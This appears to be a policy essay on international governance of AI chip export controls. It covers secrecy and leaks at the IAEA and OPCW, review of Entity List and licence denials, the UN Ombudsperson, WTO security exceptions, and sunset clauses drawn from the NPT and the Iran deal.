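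The IAEA's *Report On Iran Nuclear Safeguards Sent to Agency's Board* (2006) explains that reports to the board are restricted and that the agency cannot release them unless the board agrees. However, they go to all member states, not only the 35 on the board. Iran's ambassador complained in a letter that more than 1,000 people could open them on the agency's website, including some who no longer worked at their countries' missions. He also objected to the level of detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams. Iran had an interest in keeping the board poorly informed, but any secret is hard to protect when that many people can read it.

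Suppose that each reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. With 1,000 readers, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The council in the Johor example has four suppliers and three importing states. If each sends three readers, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the suppliers alone. If readers from importing states were ten times as likely to leak as the others, the chance would be about 10 per cent, roughly the same as for a board of 35 governments that each sent three readers as trustworthy as the suppliers'. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a regime should worry about the number of readers at least as much as their nationality.

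Governments also pass intelligence to the IAEA, which has relied on it more since inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, writes that a government will degrade evidence such as photographs before handing it over to protect its methods, which makes the evidence harder for the agency to authenticate. A government can thus limit how others use its intelligence by choosing what to give and in what form.

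The International Atomic Energy Agency can still reject intelligence it receives. In 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, accepted intelligence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia objected, and its diplomats spent several years criticising the agency's approach as "intelligence-driven". An importing state on a chip board might have the same doubts as Russia, but far less intelligence of its own to settle them.

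### Who has leaked

Governments that supply intelligence and equipment can also misuse their access. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the Gulf War, depended heavily on experts and technology from member governments. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from the commission's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to a Washington Post report described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they also hid antennas in the system to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The commission did not know about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its task. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly.

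The US government confirmed a separate operation to intercept Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said in a press report reprinted by the Global Policy Forum that the commission had run its own eavesdropping until March 1998, when the United States took over. In an article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (1999), he added that Britain withdrew its staff because the United States would not explain how it would use the data.

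The affair became public through another leak in January 1999, when newspapers reported it using sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, according to the Arms Control Association. IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) recounts that American officials blamed Annan's aides for the leak. Iraq was already blocking inspections, and the scandal strengthened calls to abolish the commission. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments.

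That advice would be hard to follow in a chip regime, since many of the people who understand AI chips work for American companies or agencies. Equipment that reports a chip's location to an international body could also reveal to the US government what the chip is doing. Importing states should therefore insist that their own engineers can examine any monitoring device before a data centre installs it.

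The sources of the IAEA's leaks are harder to identify. In June 2020, a confidential report on Iran reached Western news agencies minutes after board members received it, according to a Russian envoy in TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*. Reports were still leaking in 2026. The Cyprus Mail (2026) described another in February, on the day the agency sent it to members, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) covered a third in June.

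In November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry attributed the leaks to American and European pressure, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The head of Iran's nuclear organisation accused Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's Director General, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Both accusations come from a government in a long dispute with the agency, and neither report cites an independent finding.

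The source is a little clearer in a case from 2012. The Associated Press published a document with calculations about the power of a nuclear explosion and said it came from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. Hibbs concluded from conversations with insiders that the IAEA had probably already seen the document.

Iran has also obtained the agency's secrets. In May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" of this, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters report. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask. It noted that the agency did not explain how Iran got them. Chip suppliers would fear a similar leak that showed a smuggler which records inspectors will ask for. But Iran had no seat on the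 agency's board at the time, so excluding a state from a board does not necessarily prevent it from obtaining documents.

At the OPCW, the known breaches came from staff. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) examined how an unofficial assessment of the 2018 attack on Douma, in Syria, had reached a website. It found that one former inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing material with the highest confidentiality classification, and that a second had discussed confidential information with staff who did not need to know it. Both had signed secrecy agreements, and they refused to cooperate with the investigation. The investigation could not prove that either had sent the assessment to the website.

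The suspected or confirmed sources in these cases include a major power's technicians, officials of an unnamed government and staff of international organisations. None of the cases has been traced to an elected board member from a developing country. This should reassure suppliers somewhat, but leaks to the press are the easiest kind to notice. If an official in an importing state warned a smuggler, the smuggler would reroute the shipment and the regime might never learn of the leak.

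### Ways to vote without seeing everything

**Graded access** would give different groups of governments different versions of a case. For the Johor halt, the seven council members could see the original evidence, the 35 board members a report, and everyone else only statistics. If Thailand were outside the council, it could not check whether the evidence was as strong as the report suggested. A supplier might also use a high secrecy grade to hide a weak case. Under OPCW rules, nobody can lower the grade of information a state supplies without that state's written consent, and the grade lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. A chip treaty could make grades expire after two years unless the supplier gave a reason for renewing them.

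A **cleared secretariat** could read the full file and write a sanitised summary for those who vote. The summary might say that two sources had reported the booking and that staff considered both reliable, without identifying either. But the council could not check whether the sources were independent. If each is wrong one time in five, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is

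0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent.

If the second source repeated the first, the chance is 20 per cent. The secretariat should therefore have to state whether the sources are independent and how it knows. Its staff also need a confidential way to object if they think a summary overstates the case. Without one, they may go to the press.

Importing states could instead appoint security-cleared representatives to read the file and vote on their behalf. They could not tell their own ministries what they had read, so governments would have to trust their judgement without being able to check it. Who grants the clearances also matters. Ritter's account of the eavesdropping in Iraq describes an operation that was under American control and open only to foreigners with the right clearance. If the US government vetted Malaysia's representatives, it could reject anyone likely to ask awkward questions. A vetting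 office run jointly by suppliers and importers would be fairer, though suppliers might show less to the representatives it cleared.

Publishing only aggregate figures can keep companies' orders secret. The regime could publish the number of H100-equivalents that each country received without naming the buyers, much as Iran's agreement allows the IAEA to publish totals of nuclear material. This fails if a country has too few buyers. If Thailand's total is 10,000 and one of its two buyers bought 6,000, that company can work out that its rival bought 4,000. The regime could combine Thailand's figure with Malaysia's, but then Indonesia could not check whether either country had exceeded its quota. Totals also would not show whether a company had reported its purchases honestly. Only inspectors with access to its records could establish that.

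The last option is to **separate rule-making from case files**. Importing states would vote on control lists, country classifications and quotas, while a smaller body dealt with individual shipments. But the importing states could not see how officials applied the rules they had voted for. A neutral test for diversion risk might in practice catch Malaysian companies and spare American ones in the same city. Importing states could detect this if the smaller body published its decisions by country and by the nationality of the buyer's owner, again as long as there were enough cases to hide individual companies.

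### Which decisions need secret evidence

| Decision | Need for secret evidence | Best arrangement | What an importing state cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Small | Open debate, with a summary of any intelligence | Claims about secret military uses |
| How countries are classified | Moderate | Published criteria and sanitised summaries | The reliability of reports of diversion |
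| How much each may receive | Small | Aggregate figures by country | Whether individual companies reported honestly |
| Individual licences | Large | Cleared secretariat and a small panel | How the panel treated similar buyers elsewhere |
| Emergency action | Large | Full access for a small council | For states outside it, the strength of the evidence |

Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to exclude importing states from decisions about control lists and quotas. For example, governments would not have needed to see any licence files to debate whether the Diffusion Rule's cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents was enough for Brazil or Indonesia. Suppliers may have other reasons to refuse importing states a vote, such as keeping control of the supply, but they should have to defend those reasons openly.

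Country classification is harder because it can depend on intelligence about smuggling. When Lutnick described a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in five countries, a shared regime could have required a summary for each country of the number of suspected cases, the period and the methods. Without needing the informants' names, Thailand might have replied that some of the chips had passed through the country only on paper, or that it had since closed the route.

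Decisions on licences and emergency halts need secret evidence, and so would a buyer's appeal against a refusal. But much of that evidence becomes less sensitive with time. Once the Malaysian authorities had charged the freight firm in Johor, for example, its booking records would probably come out in court. The council could send the board its file a year after each halt, removing only the details that would still endanger a source. Importing states outside the council would get this information too late to help the affected buyer, but they could check whether earlier summaries had been accurate before deciding how far to trust the next one.

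## Independent review of licence denials and blacklistings

A refused buyer needs a reviewer who can examine the evidence and change the decision while the chips are still worth having. Under American law, the agency that refused the licence also decides the appeal, and the courts can do very little. The United Nations gives people on one of its terrorism blacklists a better review. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a weaker procedure that only governments can use.

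### Appealing against a refused licence

Suppose a Thai company orders 1,000 H100s, and the American seller applies for a licence. If officials intend to refuse, they follow the steps in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications*:

1. The bureau (BIS) writes to the applicant within five days of its decision. It states the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the refusal. It also lists any changes that would make it reconsider.
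2. The applicant has 20 days to respond.
3. If the applicant has heard nothing more by the 45th day after the notice, the refusal becomes final.
4. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* sends appeals to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The under secretary can pass an appeal to another bureau official and can refuse a request for a hearing. The decision must include written reasons, but the only deadline is "a reasonable time". The refusal normally stays in force during the appeal. Singapore's minister discussed continued access to chips with the current under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, in November, so formal appeals and informal talks go to the same person.

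Anyone "directly and adversely affected" may appeal. That could include the Thai buyer, although BIS sends its reasons to the applicant, so the buyer depends on the seller to pass them on. A Thai ministry that had ordered the chips for its own supercomputer might also qualify. Thailand itself almost certainly could not appeal on the basis of its interest in the growth of its data-centre industry.

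Nobody can use this procedure to appeal against a regulation, which rules out a challenge to the November 2026 list of five countries. A government can ask BIS to change a regulation at any time, but BIS has no deadline for answering.

### Getting off the Entity List

The Entity List has a separate procedure. On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred. BIS will presume denial of any licence to supply them.

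A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, makes these decisions. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the committee's rules, shows how much harder it is to leave the list than to join it. A majority can add a company, but removal must be unanimous. Suppose that all five departments vote and that each, independently, has an 80 per cent chance of favouring removal. At least three will favour it 94 per cent of the time, but all five will agree only

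0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent

of the time. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to a higher committee, where a majority is enough, and eventually to the president. The company cannot. It sends in a written request, on which the committee should vote within 30 days unless its members all agree to wait. The reply has to state the decision but need not explain it, and the company cannot appeal.

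BIS added 143 entities to the Entity List in 2025 and removed one, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It neither added nor removed any in the first half of 2026. Few companies seem to request removal. BIS expects about 20 to request removal from the Entity List or a related list, each spending about 15 hours on the paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). Some companies may not apply because they expect to be refused.

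More companies could soon have a reason to ask. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025 would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed entities. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the rule until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, a Malaysian subsidiary of a listed company could lose its supplies without any official having looked at its conduct. The subsidiary could then ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry.

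### What the courts would not do for Esquel

In July 2020, BIS listed the Xinjiang spinning mill of Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker, for using forced labour, which the company denied. Esquel sued a year later, and on 31 July 2021 the committee voted to remove the mill on certain conditions. By late August officials still could not say when they would remove it, according to Esquel Group (2021), and the company went back to court.

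Esquel lost there, and lost again on appeal in July 2022. Judge Katsas (2022) explained in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which let American courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Esquel could therefore argue only that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. To win, it had to show that BIS had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

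Esquel argued that the section of the Act creating the list mentions weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights. The court replied that another section allows any further action needed to carry out the Act, whose aims include protecting human rights. Esquel also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could ever be enough for such a challenge to succeed. They declined to examine the facts because that would have restored the kind of review Congress had excluded.

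Proof of a factual mistake would therefore probably not get a chip company removed from the Entity List. Two later Supreme Court rulings have not changed this much. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Moloney's *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (2025) predicts that the ruling will bring more litigation against agencies and notes that BIS relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply here. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Court described an *ultra vires* claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, as the Esquel judges had.

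Companies may have more success requesting documents. In October 2025 a judge found that BIS had not justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). Such requests could eventually reveal why a company was listed, but they would not give it access to chips.

A foreign government would face the same obstacles, and American judges have also been reluctant to let foreign states sue on behalf of their people. In 2000 an appeals court refused to let Mexico sue on behalf of Mexican workers at an egg farm in Maine.

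### Why companies do better against the Pentagon

The US Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which had 188 names by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can challenge their listing under the Administrative Procedure Act, and several have won.

The phone maker Xiaomi sued in 2021 over its inclusion in an earlier version of the US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The department had relied largely on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. A judge suspended the listing in March, two months after the department announced it, and the department agreed in May to drop it.

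In August 2026 another judge suspended the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. The department's public justification was one sentence long, and the judge found all three of its grounds faulty, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Officials believed a state-owned group held 5.32 per cent of WuXi because they had misread the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The real stake was about 0.001 per cent. Customers had begun to leave within weeks of the listing.

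The drone maker DJI had a more mixed result a week later. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) rejected DJI's complaint that it had received no advance warning, because DJI still led the world market and so had not lost its business. The appeals court also let the department infer from a news article that DJI received Chinese subsidies. But it sent the case back because the department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the lower court had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. The lower court can now read the secret version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it.

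Some challenges fail, as when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) upheld the listing of Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer. Even after WuXi's win, the department can list the company again if it describes the evidence accurately. This kind of review mainly catches careless mistakes and leaves officials to judge what is dangerous.

The Entity List's protection from review is hard to defend when companies can challenge the Pentagon's list in court. The Pentagon's list mostly affects a company's reputation and its business with the US government, whereas the Entity List can cut off its supply of chips. Both lists involve national security, and judges have handled secret evidence in the Pentagon cases.

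### The Kadi cases and the UN Ombudsperson

The strongest international precedent began in October 2001, when a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. The listing obliged every country to freeze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and only a government could ask the committee to remove him.

In September 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU regulation that froze Yassin Kadi's assets, because he had been given no chance to defend himself and no effective review by a court. It gave the EU three months to repair the procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN sanctions committee's reasons and kept the freeze. The court ruled for him again in 2013, holding that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one of the reasons. If the authorities will not show the judges secret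 evidence, the judges must decide without it.

These rulings put European governments in a difficult position, since obeying the Security Council could mean breaking EU law. The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an independent Ombudsperson for the list, which now covers ISIL as well as Al-Qaida, and strengthened the office in 2011. A listed person can apply directly:

1. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, with a possible extension of two months.
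2. For another two months, which can also become four, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the applicant, often in person, and hears the answers.
3. The Ombudsperson reports to the committee on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, whatever the position was originally.
4. The committee has up to 30 days to consider the report.
5. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it.

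This is a reverse veto in favour of the applicant, except that any member can refer the case to the Security Council. The person stays on the list while the Council decides, so a permanent member could perhaps keep a name on the list by referring the case and then vetoing the removal.

The office has handled around a hundred cases, and roughly two thirds of the completed ones ended in removal. The committee has never overruled a recommendation to delist, and no member seems to have tried. It removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review. People with weak cases may not apply, so we can't infer from the success rate that two thirds of the whole list was wrong. Even so, the office's record contrasts strikingly with BIS's single removal in eighteen months.

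The office has weaknesses that a chip regime should avoid. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, and Daniel Kipfer Fasciati left the post in 2021 after complaining that the contract did not protect the office's independence. Governments decide what secret material to share, and only about twenty have formal arrangements to do so. Other UN sanctions lists have no equivalent office. Kipfer's successor, Richard Malanjum, is a former chief justice of Malaysia, so governments have already entrusted sensitive files to a judge from a country that imports chips.

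The Security Council accepted independent review because courts in countries that had to apply its list were refusing to do so. BIS applies its list alone, so it faces no such pressure. If the supplier states adopted a common blacklist, however, the Netherlands would have to apply it under EU law, and a company on it could cite the *Kadi* rulings to challenge its listing. The United States would then have a reason to accept independent review, since a European court might otherwise strike out a listing that US officials wanted ASML to follow.

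### What trade law offers

Under the WTO's rules, only governments can bring a case, so a company that is refused a licence has to persuade its own government to bring one.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits export restrictions, including those that work through licences, so an importing state would appear to have a good claim. But Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each government judges this for itself and that a WTO panel can only take note of its decision.

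A panel rejected that view in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel reasoned as follows:

- Whether an emergency exists is a question of fact that the panel can decide.
- A government may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith.
- The measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests.

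Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had clearly been in a state of emergency since 2014. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs, finding no emergency serious enough to justify them.

Thailand could argue that there is no emergency between it and the United States. The United States would answer that the emergency concerns China and that Thailand is a smuggling route. The Russian case supports that answer, since Russia had also restricted goods on their way to third countries. Thailand might do better to challenge the exemption for American-owned data centres by asking how a parent company's nationality affects the risk of diversion. The United States could reply that it can prosecute an American parent more easily, and a panel would probably find that plausible.

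No WTO panel has yet ruled on chip controls, as Kumar's Völkerrechtsblog essay notes. China filed a complaint in December 2022 about that October's controls, but it never reached a panel. Even a clear win might achieve little. The WTO adopts panel rulings unless all members agree to reject them, but a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States appealed the steel rulings to that body, which left them without legal force.

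Some WTO members, including Brazil, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, so Brazil could get a final ruling on a Dutch or Japanese control. The United States has not joined them. The Russian case also took two years from the creation of the panel to its report, and a refused chip would be well out of date by then.

### A review panel for chips

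A chip treaty could adopt the Ombudsperson's direct access and default in favour of removal, along with the WTO's plausibility test. It would need different rules for companies and for countries.

| Question | Refused licence or blacklisting | Country classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | The seller, the buyer or listed company, or the buyer's government | The government concerned |
| What the supplier must disclose | The main facts, in enough detail to answer | The criteria, and how the country scored on each |
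| Secret evidence | Cleared panel members and a special advocate read it | The same, with a public summary |
| Standard of review | A reasonable and credible basis on today's facts | Equal treatment of countries and a plausible link to diversion |
| Deadline | 60 days | 120 days |
| Remedy | Reversal unless the regime's council upholds the decision | Reasons, then reconsideration within 90 days |

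**Who may file.** Companies should be able to file on their own or through their governments. The November rule includes a warning that countries which "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and a lower status in American export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A government worried about these penalties may be reluctant to accuse Washington of a mistake.

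Many weak cases could overwhelm the panel. Nine members sitting in groups of three, with each group handling two cases at a time, could decide about 36 cases a year if each took 60 days. That would cover the 20 removal requests that BIS expects, but not a challenge to every refused licence. The panel could dismiss hopeless claims within ten days and charge a fee that it refunds to applicants who win.

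**Disclosure and secrets.** A buyer cannot answer a charge as vague as "risk of diversion", but it can try to disprove a specific one, such as "You sold servers to a company that moved them to Hong Kong in March". Where a specific charge would expose a source, a special advocate (a security-cleared lawyer who acts for the buyer) could read the file and challenge it in private, as in some British and Canadian security cases. The advocate usually cannot discuss the file with the buyer, which makes innocent explanations hard to spot. The panel should therefore also adopt the rule from the second *Kadi* judgment and ignore any evidence that the supplier chooses to withhold from its members.

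The panel would check whether the facts behind a refusal were credible and leave the supplier to decide how much risk to accept. Suppliers will object that a refusal is a prediction about risk, which judges are badly placed to make, but the panel would not have to make that prediction. This standard of review would have caught the mistake about WuXi's ownership. It might well have left Megaspeed on the list if officials had good evidence of its earlier sales, even without proof of what it planned to do next.

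The easiest remedy for suppliers to accept is an order to give reasons, which would already improve on the Entity List procedure. An order to reconsider goes further, but the same officials may repeat their decision in better language. If the panel could reverse refusals, a finding for the buyer would take effect after 30 days unless the regime's council voted to uphold the refusal. If the seven-member council from the Johor example used the same voting rule as for confirming a halt, the three suppliers not involved would need at least one importing state to vote with them to uphold it.

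The United States would be very reluctant to let an international council overturn one of its licence decisions. It might let the council reverse decisions on a blacklist that it shared with other suppliers, and agree to have new officials reconsider decisions on its own licences. Importing states should probably accept that compromise if it came with a deadline. They should also insist that a buyer that wins its case keep its original place in the seller's queue, because otherwise the chips could already have gone to somebody else.

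### A denied order in Thailand

The Thai company's 1,000 H100s show why the deadline matters. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a 60-day review would cost it

1,000 × $2 × 24 × 60 = $2.88 million

in lost income, before counting savings on electricity and staff. A nine-month review like the Ombudsperson's would cost almost $13 million, and the company might have lost its customers by then.

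Suppose BIS refused the licence because it believed that a Chinese military supplier owned a fifth of the Thai company. The company learns the reason by day 10, and by day 20 it sends in its share register, which shows that the investor is an unrelated firm with a similar name. The panel can check this without secret evidence and rule well before day 60. Under present law, the company would have to rely on BIS to notice the mistake, since judges would be unlikely to correct it.

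Now suppose the register is accurate but an informant has reported a secret plan to rent the chips to a Chinese laboratory. The special advocate asks how the informant knows, and whether any document confirms the report. If the panel finds the report credible, the refusal stands. The panel could suggest conditions that would address the concern, such as regular audits of the data centre's customers, and the company could reapply. A wrongly accused company might lose such a case, because it could not answer a report it had never seen.

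### Brazil's place on the list

Brazil would be a good first case on classification. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the November rule gives no reason for including Brazil among the five countries. The article suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém. TikTok, whose parent company is China's ByteDance, plans to use a data centre there.

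The panel would first ask which test BIS had applied. The rule's summary refers to a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, and its main text to an "unacceptable" one. A country could easily meet the first test but not the second. The panel would then ask for Brazil's results and those of comparable countries that BIS left off the list. The judges in DJI's case refused to make the Pentagon compare DJI with Volkswagen and Nissan, partly because officials cannot investigate every company in the world. Comparing countries is much more manageable because there are fewer than 200 of them.

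If Pecém turned out to be the reason, Brazil would have a strong reply. The rule already has a separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, so one such project would not justify also requiring a licence for a Brazilian university or bank with no Chinese customers. BIS would have to produce evidence that chips were leaving Brazil, or reconsider. Singapore would probably have a weaker case because of the allegations about Megaspeed, although it could cite its cooperation with American checks.

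The panel itself should not be able to reclassify Brazil. How much risk to tolerate from a country is a political decision, and suppliers would be more likely to ignore the panel than to let it make that decision. Importing states would therefore still be subject to criteria that suppliers have written to suit themselves. Kumar raises a similar objection to his own reform proposals, since technologically stronger states would still have more influence over which criteria counted as principled. A review panel can make a supplier apply its criteria to everyone, but Brazil would need a vote on the rules to change those criteria.

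## Sunset clauses and compulsory review

A review panel could check that BIS had applied its criteria to Brazil fairly, but the criteria would stay in force until American officials chose to change them. A sunset clause makes a control lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. Without one, Brazil has to persuade Washington to repeal a licence requirement, and Washington can keep it by doing nothing. With a two-year sunset clause, the requirement's supporters would have to make their case again and win a decision to keep it.

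Two other devices make governments revisit a control. Under compulsory review, they must discuss it by a set date, but it continues if they cannot agree, so importing states are guaranteed only a meeting. Under a rising threshold, the control stays but its limit loosens on a timetable; for example, a cap might double every year. Expiry gives importing states more bargaining power than either device.

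### American controls with end dates

Since 2012, BIS has used a one-year sunset clause for items that it considers sensitive but has not yet given a regular entry on its control list. It puts them in a temporary category called 0Y521. After a year, an item leaves the category and rarely needs a licence, unless BIS has moved it to a regular entry or extended the classification. BIS can extend the classification twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. Any extension beyond three years requires the under secretary to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that determination.

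In January 2020 BIS applied the category to software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It extended the control in 2021 and 2022.

The rule about international proposals gives other governments a small part in the decision, because the United States has to explain to them why everyone should control the item. But it only has to submit the proposal, so the American control would continue even if Russia vetoed the proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS did not use this category for its main AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which had no end date.

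Congress tried a sunset clause on a much larger scale in the Export Administration Act of 1979, the law behind American controls on dual-use goods, which expired every few years unless Congress renewed it. The act lapsed in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001, usually because politicians could not agree on a replacement. In 1990, Congress passed a renewal, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it because it would have forced him to impose sanctions over chemical weapons.

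The US Export Administration Act of 1979 was out of force for about 27 of the 39 years before Congress replaced it in 2018 with a law that has no end date. Exporters noticed little change, because each time the Act lapsed the president kept the same regulations in force under emergency powers. The lapses mainly weakened enforcement. Fines were lower for a time, and export-control agents had to become deputy US marshals because their own police powers had expired.

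The emergencies also have a sunset clause, since each one ends after a year unless the president, who relies on its powers, renews it. Congress can end an emergency, but in practice it needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. A sunset clause therefore does little for importing states if the supplier can renew the control alone or extend it under another law.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

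The NPT, which came into force in 1970, was limited at first to 25 years because some states without nuclear weapons did not want to give them up forever while five others kept theirs. The treaty called for a conference at the end of that term, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and most Western countries wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and several other states proposed renewable periods of 25 years, which would have given them another chance to bargain in 2020. More than 100 of the 178 parties sponsored the indefinite extension, over the 90 needed, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote.

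States without nuclear weapons received several promises in return:

- a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings before the conference held every five years;
- a list of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and early negotiations on ending the production of bomb material;
- a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

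The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect immediately and permanently, while the promises made alongside it depended on what the nuclear powers did later. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons have never begun, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons.

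Most states without nuclear weapons also gain from the treaty because it restrains their neighbours, and many wanted it to be permanent for that reason, so it would be unfair to call it simply a bad deal. Chip importers have less of this shared interest. Malaysia is safer if Indonesia has no nuclear weapons, but gains little security from Indonesia lacking AI chips.

Since 1995 the NPT has had compulsory reviews but no expiry date. Its parties agreed on a final document in 2000 and 2010 but failed to do so in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone promised in 1995, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

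The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to the meeting because he saw no consensus. Much of the disagreement was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke to the Arms Control Association, the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

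*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue in each of these three years. Any party could block a document on which the rest largely agreed. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty stayed in force unchanged, so a government content with it lost very little. Six months later the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

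A chip regime with compulsory reviews but no expiry date would probably keep its old cap. The cap would continue if members could not agree on a new one, and suppliers who liked it would have no reason to compromise. Importing states should therefore be very reluctant to trade an expiry date for a promise of regular reviews.

### Expiry dates in the Iran deal

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions. The limits had different end dates. A cap on the number of working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years. Limits on enrichment levels and stockpile size were to last 15 years, and monitoring of uranium ore was to last 25. The UN Security Council also kept an arms embargo until October 2020 and restrictions on missiles until October 2023.

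The UN arms embargo on Iran shows a sunset clause working as intended. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the embargo, which required nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting for the extension. Russia and China voted against it and the other 11 members abstained, so the embargo lapsed.

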